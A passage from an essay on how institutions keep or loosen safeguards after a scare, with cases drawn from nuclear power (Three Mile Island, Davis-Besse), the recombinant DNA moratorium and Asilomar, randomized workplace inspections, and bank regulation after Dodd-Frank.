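By the industry's count, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC's count of significant events fell from more than two per reactor in 1985 to fewer than one for every ten reactors by 2000. Place, an INPO executive, calls the industry's improvement over forty years "pretty remarkable" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), though he gives the plants most of the credit.

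It is uncertain how much of this INPO caused. The NRC tightened its rules over the same years, and plant staff gained experience. Owners also had a commercial reason to prevent unplanned shutdowns, since Place estimates that even a simple one costs about $10 million. But in a 1998 study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns, according to Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. Fewer shutdowns do not necessarily mean a plant is safe, because a part can corrode for years while the plant runs smoothly.

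No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, over roughly 4,500 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). Suppose the risk had stayed at one meltdown in 500 reactor-years, which was roughly the industry's experience up to the accident. The chance of the later record would then have been

(1 − 1/500)^4500 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 8,000. Either the plants became much safer, or 1979 was very bad luck. But the calculation that gave an upper limit on the shuttle's failure rate gives one here too:

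1 − 0.05^(1/4500) ≈ 0.0007

That is about one in 1,500 a year, so the record alone cannot show that the plants meet the common target of less than one in 10,000. The calculation also treats all American reactors as alike and leaves out other countries, where reactors melted down at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

### The argument that some systems must fail

Charles Perrow, who wrote a paper on Three Mile Island for the Kemeny Commission, doubted that better management could prevent such accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that the danger comes from two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly, with little slack, so nobody has time to work out what is wrong.

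A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem there can usually wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, the stuck valve, the misleading light and the operators' training might each have done little harm alone, but together they caused an accident that a trained crew failed to prevent. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were bound to happen eventually, however rarely.

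Charles Perrow thought management could not prevent all accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because the two properties need opposite kinds of organisation. Operators of a complex system need freedom to investigate and improvise, while operators of a tightly coupled one need to immediately do exactly what they have rehearsed. The Berkeley group's work on aircraft carriers is a direct reply to Perrow, since crews seemed to manage both by shifting authority as the pace changed. But sailors can see much of the danger on a flight deck, whereas nobody in the control room at Three Mile Island could see the water level in the reactor.

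The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation or an accidental war, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal to take off instead, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

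Sagan also argued that backups can create new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber near its missile-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, partly so that if communications failed, the crew could report whether the base had been attacked. In 1968 the bomber on that duty crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had exploded and destroyed the radar, commanders in the United States might have taken the accident for a Soviet attack.

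La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had described how a few organisations avoided accidents and had never claimed that good management made them impossible. This is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test. Its supporters can count the officer on the runway as a safeguard that worked, while Sagan can count him as luck. If an organisation does have a disaster, supporters can decide that it was never a high-reliability organisation. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because he can say that an industry with a clean record has not yet had its accident. It is more useful to ask what stopped each near miss from becoming an accident. A safeguard designed for that purpose is more likely than luck to work next time.

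### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

In early March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing one of the nozzles that carry control rods through the head, or lid, of the reactor vessel. The nozzle tipped to one side, which should have been impossible. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked from it and eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple through more than six inches of steel.

Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding the coolant in, and it was not designed to do so. The lining had bulged and showed signs of cracking. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, concludes that the core would probably have melted if the lining and the back-up systems had both failed.

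The industry had foreseen this kind of corrosion. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* says that in 1993 the plants' owners assured the agency that routine inspections would reveal any acid damage well before it became dangerous, and the NRC agreed. But tests had suggested that a leak too small for the plants' instruments to measure could corrode about four inches of steel a year.

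Staff at Davis-Besse had plenty of warning signs. In 1999 the filters on the radiation monitors clogged so often that staff scheduled replacements every other day, and a laboratory found rust in them. During refuelling in 2000, inspectors found about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits that had leaked from around the reactor head, and people on the inspection video talked about "mountains" of boron. Managers stopped the cleaning before it was finished, partly to keep to the schedule. Quality auditors then praised the cleaning as thorough, though they had not watched it.

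Engineers had first proposed larger openings for inspecting and cleaning the head in 1990. Managers cancelled that proposal and deferred a second one at least eleven times. The number of engineers fell from 218 to 123 in the ten years to 2001. In May 2001, one of the remaining engineers told an industry workshop about an earlier case of acid corrosion at the plant and explained that red-brown deposits meant the steel was corroding.

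Davis-Besse therefore had much the same problem as NASA, even though the nuclear industry had resident inspectors, ratings and an institute for sharing lessons. The NRC considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a "good performer" during the years when the corrosion was probably growing, and GAO found that this led to fewer inspections and questions. The agency's senior inspector at the plant knew about the deposits in 2000 but did not tell his supervisor, because he trusted a corrosion programme that he had reviewed favourably. Inspectors rated numerous faults at the plant "green", or very low in significance, but none of them involved the leaks. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to check how it had rated the plant. The NRC task force found that some outside reviewers had noted the leaks and the earlier corrosion but had not connected them.

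The NRC also agreed to a delay. In 2001 workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found a more dangerous kind of nozzle crack, and the agency asked the plants at highest risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling, in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut FirstEnergy's plant, but the two sides agreed on a deadline of 16 February. GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for such a decision, borrowed rules meant for licence changes and gave no rationale for more than a year. The NRC's estimate of the risk was too low but still exceeded the level it generally accepted.

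Defenders of the system point out that workers found the cavity before anyone was hurt. The NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* correctly describes the near-failure of one of three barriers between the fuel and the environment, though engineers later found that debris from a leak there might have damaged some of the emergency pumps. The defenders' better argument is that the workers were at the nozzle because the NRC, which had followed reports of cracking since a French case in 1991, had insisted that FirstEnergy examine every nozzle.

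*Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a government summary of the case, attributes the discovery to chance. This is partly right, because the inspectors were looking for cracked nozzles rather than missing steel, and the lining happened to hold for the seven weeks of the delay. But the case does not fit Perrow's theory well, because the corrosion took years and staff could probably have found it if they had finished cleaning the head.

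In a confidential report that reached the *New York Times*, INPO then warned its members that the root cause at Davis-Besse might be a wider problem. According to Ideastream Public Media (2002), INPO identified that cause as putting production ahead of safety.

### Relying on a good record

In 2026 the NRC planned to reduce inspections across the industry, partly because its chair, Ho Nieh, thought the industry's safety culture was very strong. Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He may be right, but INPO was intrusive at Peach Bottom too, and the managers there resisted it until the NRC shut the plant. Davis-Besse shows the risk of giving a plant less scrutiny because it has a good reputation.

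INPO may also cover less of the industry in future. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, but in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined its scheme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later. Aalo Atomics, which is developing small reactors, thought it too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee them. INPO built its methods around large conventional plants, so some changes for smaller ones would be reasonable. Insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge, so they may push the newcomers to join.

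## The view that the first alarm was too great

People who have just had a scare usually know little about the danger. If they later find that it is smaller than they feared, they ought to relax. An institution that never relaxes will keep paying for protection it doesn't need. The NRC, for example, plans fewer inspections because American reactors have a good record. That record may be partly luck, but the reactors may also be as safe as it suggests.

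Aaron Wildavsky argued that unnecessary protection can itself cause deaths, and Cass Sunstein tried to explain why frightened people demand so much of it. Genetic engineering is a good test of their case because some of the scientists who raised the alarm in 1974 withdrew their warning within four years.

### What precautions cost

Wildavsky (1979) wrote to *American Scientist* four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began. In the letter, *Trial Without Error*, he said the accident had not changed his mind. He had argued that a society that refuses all risks ends up less safe, because people learn what is dangerous largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Engineers can improve the first model of a machine only if somebody builds and runs it. A regulator who demands proof of harmlessness in advance prevents that learning. Such proof is also very expensive, because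 someone can always think of another way harm could occur.

Precautions can also push people towards greater danger. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a favourable review of Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety* (1988), gives the example of needless airline precautions that raise fares, so that more people drive. Suppose a rule prevents two air deaths a year but moves a million 500-kilometre trips a year onto the roads. At five deaths per billion kilometres, the extra driving would kill two or three people a year, and nobody would connect their deaths with the rule.

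Wildavsky distinguished between anticipation, which means preventing predicted harms, and resilience, the ability to recover from unpredicted ones. He wanted some of each, but according to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, he preferred anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If they lack either kind of knowledge, they will probably spend money on the wrong danger and have less left for the one that occurs.

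Short thought this went too far. Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across a whole society, but the people who benefit from an experiment are often not those who suffer from its errors. Wildavsky also took the long rise in life expectancy as proof that new technologies do more good than harm. Short replied that some of the credit belongs to governments that monitored public health, which is a form of anticipation. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, agreed with most of the book but observed that more wealth does not always bring better health. Utah was poorer than Nevada, but its people lived much longer.

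Trial and error also requires errors that people can survive and notice in time. If a technician catches an infection from a laboratory culture, others can learn to handle the culture more carefully, but that lesson comes too late if the infection has already spread around the world. Wildavsky partly allowed for this, since he would still have guarded against the most likely or most dangerous harms. But in 1974 biologists did not know which harms those were.

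### Reacting to the outcome and ignoring the odds

Sunstein (2002) attributes excessive alarm to what he calls probability neglect. In *Probability Neglect*, published a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he argues that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people react to how bad the outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is.

*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports two experiments on how people respond to frightening risks. In one, participants said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the researchers described the cancer vividly, participants offered about the same amount for risks that differed tenfold. In the other, participants said how much they would want to be paid to accept the chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. They asked for about as much when the chance was 1 per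 cent as when the shock was certain.

A person who pays £50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk, and the same to remove a 1 in a million risk, pays ten times as much for each unit of safety in the second case. A government that answers to such voters will tend to overspend on small, frightening risks. Sunstein and Zeckhauser's examples include shark attacks and Alar, a pesticide used on apples.

If fear makes people ignore the odds, their judgement may improve as the fear fades, but they may also begin to underreact. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein treats underreaction as an equally serious problem and notes that people protect themselves much more readily when reminded of cases that went wrong. A public that has stopped thinking about an accident may therefore ignore the danger altogether. Probability neglect is a reason to distrust the first reaction to a scare, but it does not show that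 the later reaction is sound.

As a remedy, Sunstein wants to give more authority to experts who are insulated from politics. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues object in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that people's fears partly express their values, including what kind of society they want. Someone who opposes genetic engineering may be about right on the odds of an accident and still dislike what companies will do with the technology.

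### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The laboratory also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that step. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, for most of the controversy, recounts these events in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

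Scientists already had some reassuring evidence about SV40. The virus had contaminated batches of polio vaccine, and experts at a January 1973 meeting found no sign that cancer rates had changed among the several million people who had received the contaminated vaccine. But nobody had yet studied those people thoroughly. The evidence also didn't show what the virus's DNA might do inside a gut bacterium, which could multiply and spread.

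By 1973 researchers had an enzyme that cut DNA and left "sticky" ends, which made it easy to join almost any two pieces. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee also asked NIH to draw up rules and called for an international conference.

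About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to end the pause and resume most experiments, using safer laboratories (physical containment) and bacteria and viruses weakened so that they would die if they escaped (biological containment). Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, promoted biological containment. A few experiments were to remain off limits.

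Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 appeal. But the vote was a poor measure of what the scientists believed about the risk. The night before, a panel of lawyers had told them how courts might hold them liable and suggested that even the Secretary of Labor might regulate them. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

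NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories that broke them could lose federal grants, but companies followed them voluntarily. The rules did not calm everyone. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), NIH released them on the same day that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised debate on whether to let Harvard go ahead.

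Probability neglect doesn't explain the 1974 pause very well, because the scientists had no probability estimates to neglect. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. He also thinks the caution delayed the research by two or three years at most, which seems acceptable if the alternative was to learn about the harm through an accident.

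Fredrickson admits that the rules limited experiments so severely that they made it harder to find out how large the risks were, which is one of the faults Wildavsky complained of. Walters thinks the worst defect of the 1976 guidelines was that they had no clear procedure for revision. A proposal to relax a rule could therefore look like an attempt to break it.

### How the estimate of the risk came down

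The reassuring evidence came in several kinds, and none of it covered the whole field.

Much of the argument that the first alarm was too great concerned K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. K-12 came from a Stanford hospital patient in the 1920s and had been grown in laboratories ever since. At Asilomar, two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and judged that a piece of foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a dangerous pathogen. To start an epidemic, a bacterium must survive in the gut, attach itself, cause damage and spread to other people, and K-12 was bad at nearly all of this. The argument was a good one for K-12 but did not apply to other bacteria or to viruses.

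Basic biology also suggested that accidents with random DNA were less dangerous than first feared. In 1977 two groups of researchers, one led by Phillip Sharp and the other including Richard Roberts, found that the genes of animal cells and their viruses contain stretches that the cell must cut out before it can make a protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so a random piece of animal DNA in *E. coli* was unlikely to make a working toxin or hormone. The discovery gave no such reassurance about genes designed to work in bacteria, because researchers could build them artificially without these stretches, as Genentech did in 1978 to make human insulin in *E. coli*.

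NIH also sponsored a direct test of the fear about tumour viruses. Researchers under Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The results, published in 1979, mostly reassured NIH, because the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Critics pointed out that some of the recombinant DNA could still infect mice when researchers injected it.

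By 1978 American laboratories had carried out more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA, and nobody had traced an illness to them. By the calculation used for the shuttle flights, 250 safe trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.2 per cent. The laboratories had also worked under the strict rules, so their record could not show how safe the work would be without those rules.

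NIH first substantially relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and then revised them about every three months. In September 1979 its advisory committee voted to exempt most work with K-12. One member objected that supposedly disabled strains had survived in people at higher levels than expected. He also pointed out that the studies had not tested whether genes could pass to anaerobes, the most common bacteria in the gut. In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers supported serious proposals to abolish the committee and make the rules voluntary. Fredrickson preferred to relax the rules further and keep the committee. By about 1982 local institutions were handling most of the remaining oversight.

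For laboratory accidents with K-12, most of this was a fair correction. NASA's managers relaxed about foam because the shuttles kept coming back, but the biologists had studied the steps needed for harm to occur and found several of them unlikely. The scientists were probably right about K-12, even though they had an interest in the answer. By late 1977, some who had signed the 1974 appeal were urging Congress not to pass a law on their research.

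### Susan Wright and the questions left out

The historian of science Susan Wright gives the most thorough reply to this history in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argues that much scientific uncertainty remained throughout the period, so the evidence alone cannot explain why the controls were removed. She looks for the explanation in who had the power to define the problem.

The Asilomar organisers treated safety as a technical question for biologists to answer, and later meetings narrowed the question further. Wright argues that the Falmouth participants agreed on little except that K-12 was unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. They were less sure about other hazards, such as the transfer of new genes to wild bacteria, but officials and scientists presented the result as general reassurance.

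Britain had much the same evidence as the United States, but its committee, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, included trade union representatives of laboratory workers. British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978, which suggests that the committee's membership affected the outcome. After 1978 British officials worried about losing business to foreign competitors, and the two countries' policies converged again. This fits Wright's view that commercial pressure mattered but doesn't prove it, since the same scientific results had reached both countries by then.

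The Asilomar organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that they knew many participants worried about these weapons but thought the subject would provoke alarmist overreactions. The reason they gave for excluding it was that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already dealt with it. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch, notes that they also excluded the genetic alteration of human beings, so the meeting concentrated "on the means, not the ends".

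In an open letter at Asilomar, members of the activist group Science for the People said that biologists should not make decisions about recombinant DNA without the public. In *Dealing With Experts*, published in the group's magazine, Park and Thacher (1977) treated the likely uses of the technology as a separate question from accidents.

The convention was much weaker protection than the organisers implied. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, ran a large secret weapons programme for years afterwards. Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to try to make disease bacteria resistant to antibiotics, work close to one of the experiments Berg's committee had asked everyone to put off. Research into K-12 was not relevant to this danger, because a weapons laboratory would choose a bacterium that was good at infecting people.

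Wright argues that the scientists had found good reasons to worry less about laboratory accidents, but that other dangers went unexamined. A person could therefore accept all the evidence from Falmouth and still think that governments had relaxed about too much. She does not show that the early fear of laboratory accidents was right, and a conference of biologists could hardly have stopped a secret Soviet programme.

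### Pathogen research and a new alarm

The neglected questions received attention again after someone mailed letters containing anthrax in the United States in 2001. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. *What rough beast* describes how the attacks and the growing power of biotechnology led official bodies to look again at biological weapons. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) warned that the techniques behind medical advances could also help someone make new weapons.

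In 2011 two research teams, in the Netherlands and the United States, revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which natural mutations to watch for. Critics feared that the virus might escape or that somebody might copy it. Flu researchers paused such work voluntarily in January 2012 and resumed it a year later. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, then lifted the ban in December 2017 under a new system of review. The dispute grew fiercer after 2020, as people argued over whether the Covid-19 pandemic had started in a laboratory.

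American officials published a broader policy in May 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written stricter rules. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the order targeted work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. It gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

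Biologists had also met again at Asilomar that February for the fiftieth anniversary. This time the organisers put pathogen research and biological weapons on the programme, according to "If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will" in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*.

This doesn't show that NIH was wrong to relax its rules on K-12. Those rules applied to a weak bacterium carrying a piece of foreign DNA. The flu researchers started with a virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, and modified it to spread more easily.

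### What quiet years can show

People who think the first alarm was too great often point out that nothing terrible has happened since. How much this should reassure someone depends on how large they first thought the risk was.

Suppose catastrophes of some kind happen at an average rate of λ a year, and nobody knows λ. A simple way to describe that uncertainty is a gamma distribution of shape 1, which gives each possible rate a weight proportional to

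e^(−βλ)

The average of this distribution is 1/β, so a person whose best estimate is 1 in 50 a year has β = 50. If the true rate is λ, the chance of T years without a catastrophe is e^(−λT). Bayes's rule says to multiply the two:

e^(−βλ) × e^(−λT) = e^(−(β + T)λ)

This has the same form as before, with β + T in place of β, so the new estimate is 1/(β + T). In effect, the person began with β quiet years' worth of confidence and has now added T more.

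After 25 quiet years, an estimated annual risk of 1 in 50 falls by a third, to 1 in 75, but an estimate of 1 in 1,000 falls only to 1 in 1,025. Halving the lower estimate would take a thousand quiet years. Other starting distributions give somewhat different figures, but people always learn little from a quiet record that is short compared with the expected gap between catastrophes, because most of those years would have been quiet anyway.

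Years without an accident support Wildavsky's argument against people who predict disaster within a few years, but they support it much less when the feared catastrophe is rare. Suppose an accident would kill a million people and its estimated chance is 1 in 1,000 a year. The expected loss is then 1,000 lives a year, and 25 years without an accident would lower that estimate only to about 976. A government that thought the original precautions worthwhile would have almost no reason to drop them.

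Fredrickson was right not to count the 15 quiet years after the Asilomar conference as evidence for or against it. The scientists had to decide in 1975 without knowing how those years would turn out, so a good outcome cannot show that they were too cautious. A quiet record can help in estimating today's risk, but findings about the hazard itself will usually be more informative. Biologists learned more about the risk of epidemics from studies of E. coli K-12 than they could have from a few quiet years.

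The formula also assumes that λ stays the same, so that a quiet year in 1980 tells people as much about the present as a quiet year now. Genetic engineering has not stood still in that way. Researchers can order DNA by post that their predecessors could not have made, and many more laboratories can use it. Suppose each year's evidence loses a tenth of its value with every year that passes. Then 25 quiet years are worth only about nine recent ones:

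1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁴ ≈ 9.3

The estimate of 1 in 50 now falls to about 1 in 59 instead of 1 in 75. Since the sum can never exceed ten, even a century of calm would not lower the estimate below 1 in 60. If the technology also becomes more dangerous each year, the true risk may rise while the record stays clean.

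## Which safeguards last once the alarm is over

Governments can learn little about a rare danger from a period without incidents, so they usually have to choose which safeguards to keep without knowing how much they need them. Scholars disagree about whether routine oversight prevents harm, and they mostly argue from cases they chose themselves. The evidence on everyday workplace injuries is better because California once chose which workplaces to inspect partly at random.

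### A lottery for safety inspections

It is hard to tell whether inspections work. Inspectors often go where someone has just complained or been hurt, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, which makes inspections look useless. But injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so the same inspections can look effective when injuries are compared with the year before. Choosing which workplaces to inspect at random avoids both errors.

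California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 eligible firms that were not selected, each matched to an inspected firm in the same industry and region with a similar number of employees. They counted injuries from insurance claims because firms often record more injuries in their own logs after an inspector criticises them for omissions.

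The inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the controls, and their injury costs were 26 per cent lower. Levine (2012) told Congress that the decline seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. Inspections did not noticeably affect jobs, wages or sales. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6 per cent of the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

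A larger federal study initially found a smaller effect. Between 2001 and 2010, federal inspectors used a lottery to choose workplaces for inspection from 13,251 with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that, over about four years, being chosen led to 3 per cent fewer injuries that kept people off work. Arnold Ventures, which supported the study, calls this "highly suggestive but not yet strong" evidence because the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

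But the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. About a fifth of the chosen workplaces never had their inspection, and inspectors visited 24 per cent of the others within three years anyway. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that an inspection reduced serious injuries by an average of 9 per cent over five years, close to the Californian figure. They also estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

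The visits in California were ordinary ones that no scandal had prompted, so they are good evidence that routine oversight can reduce harm. Levine cautions that the study covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees in one state, and that it did not measure whether the threat of a visit also made other firms safer.

### Why the result may not carry over to catastrophes

An inspector who finds an unguarded saw can prevent an injury by getting the owner to fit a guard. But a catastrophe may come from several faults that each look harmless, even in a plant where people rarely get hurt. BP had taken low injury rates at its Texas City refinery as a sign that the plant was safe before an explosion there killed 15 workers in March 2005.

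Nor could anyone repeat the California study for catastrophes, because there would be too few of them to count. Suppose inspections reduce the rate of some accident by a fraction r, and researchers compare two groups of equal size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, they would need the uninspected group to have roughly

7.84 × (2 − r) / r²

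accidents. For a reduction of 9.4 per cent, that is about 1,700 accidents. If inspections cut the accident rate in half, the researchers would still need 47. At one meltdown in 1,000 reactor-years, the uninspected group alone would have to run for 47,000 reactor-years, about ten times as long as all American reactors have run since Three Mile Island.

A regulator could still vary its inspections at random and count smaller failures, such as emergency pumps that do not start. This would be worth doing, but it would reveal only the kinds of failure that somebody had thought to count. For rare catastrophes, the case for routine oversight therefore rests on engineering arguments and near misses rather than trials, which makes it harder to refute opponents who claim that a safeguard is unnecessary.

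### The regulatory sine curve

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks opponents of stricter financial rules usually win in the end. His 2012 paper, *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve" in which governments tighten the rules after a crisis and loosen them once it has passed.

The economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a rule costs ten banks $100 million a year each and saves 300 million people $5 a year each. The public gains $1.5 billion a year and the banks lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each bank has good reason to hire lobbyists against it, while few people will even attend a meeting to save $5.

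A crisis interrupts this because ambitious politicians can win support by taking up the public's cause, so they do the organising that individual voters wouldn't. Once the crisis passes, the politicians turn to other issues, but the banks remain. Coffee expects regulation to loosen in stages, first through weak rules for carrying out the law, then through lax enforcement, and finally through changes to the law itself.

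Downs thought that agencies founded during an alarm usually survive it. Coffee goes further, arguing that an agency may survive and still stop doing much, because the companies it regulates follow its work long after everyone else has stopped.

The cycle from alarm to routine varies greatly in length. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) traces it back to the collapse of the South Sea Company's shares in 1720. The American laws passed after the 1929 crash lasted largely intact until the 1980s, while the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis began to weaken within a few years. Coffee suggests that this is because the 1929 crash had more obvious villains. He also notes that Europe passed its reforms more slowly and had undone far less of them by 2018, perhaps because no single party can take control of the European Union.

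In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, Yale law professor Roberta Romano attributes the high cost of carrying out the 2010 reforms to the politics that produced them. On her account, some later loosening would repair flaws in the original laws. Coffee partly agrees, citing a 2002 audit requirement that proved too expensive for small companies. Ziegler and Woolley (2015), in *After Dodd-Frank*, doubt the cycle for a different reason. They found that small reform groups had joined others in a "stability alliance" that kept the industry from dominating the new rules as much as it had dominated earlier ones. But they were writing three years before Congress loosened the law.

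A curve with no fixed length can fit almost any history in which rules get stricter and then looser. It is more useful to test whether the rules loosened because organised interests pushed for it, as Coffee claims, or because evidence about the danger improved.

### Bank rules since 2010

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress required stricter standards for banking companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, wrote most of the details. Large banks had to hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and more assets they could quickly turn into cash. They also had to take stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession.

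In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank standards to $250 billion and let the Fed decide which standards to keep for banks above $100 billion. The bill passed the Senate by 67 votes to 31 and the House by 258 to 159, with substantial support from both parties (Woodall, Eitel and colleagues, 2018, *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*). In 2019 the Fed loosened its own rules for banks in the middle range. Coffee thought the original threshold was probably too low, but warned that Countrywide, the mortgage lender at the centre of the 2008 crisis, would have fallen between the old and new thresholds.

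Silicon Valley Bank was in that range too. It had more than $200 billion in assets at the end of 2022, many of them bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 its depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day. Signature Bank, in New York, failed two days later. The government guaranteed every deposit at both banks to keep the panic from spreading.

The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed Silicon Valley Bank's failure and blamed the bank's managers first, then its own supervisors, and then the loosened rules. Under the old rules, the Fed would have run its first stress test of the bank in 2020, but the new rules delayed it until 2024. The old rules would also have required the bank to hold enough liquid assets to survive thirty days of heavy withdrawals. The Fed estimated that the bank was about $8 billion short of that standard in December 2022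 and $14 billion short in February 2023.

The old rules might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) notes that the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, but part of the bank's losses came from rising rates. The missing $14 billion is also small compared with a single day's withdrawals. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved safety warnings from supervisors, three times the average for similar banks. The law firm Davis Polk reads a separate report by the Fed's inspector general as putting more of the blame on the supervisors and little on the loosened rules.

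The failures set off another round of reform, but this time it produced no new capital rules. In July 2023 regulators proposed raising large banks' capital by about 19 per cent, and the banks fought the plan hard. Reuters' *Amerikanische Großbanken müssen künftig weniger Kapital vorhalten* (2026) calls the replacement plan a victory for Wall Street after years of lobbying. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026), the new proposals would cut the main capital requirement by 4.8 per cent for the largest banks and 7.8 per cent for smaller ones. Michael Barr, who had led the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank, was the only Fed board member to vote against them.

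The Fed has loosened other rules as well. In June 2026 its head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, said it would soon move the thresholds for stricter treatment again (Bautzer, 2026, *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*). On 30 September the Fed voted 6 to 1 to ask for public comment on its stress-test scenarios every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

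Coffee built his theory on banking, and it fits well there. For years the industry asked for looser rules, and it mostly got them. Bowman may also be right that strict requirements on low-risk lending do harm, though the 2023 failures count against the claim that mid-sized banks pose little danger to other banks. The weak response in 2023 suggests adding to the theory that reform depends on how much public anger a crisis causes. No depositor lost money and the panic lasted only weeks, so politicians had little anger to organise.

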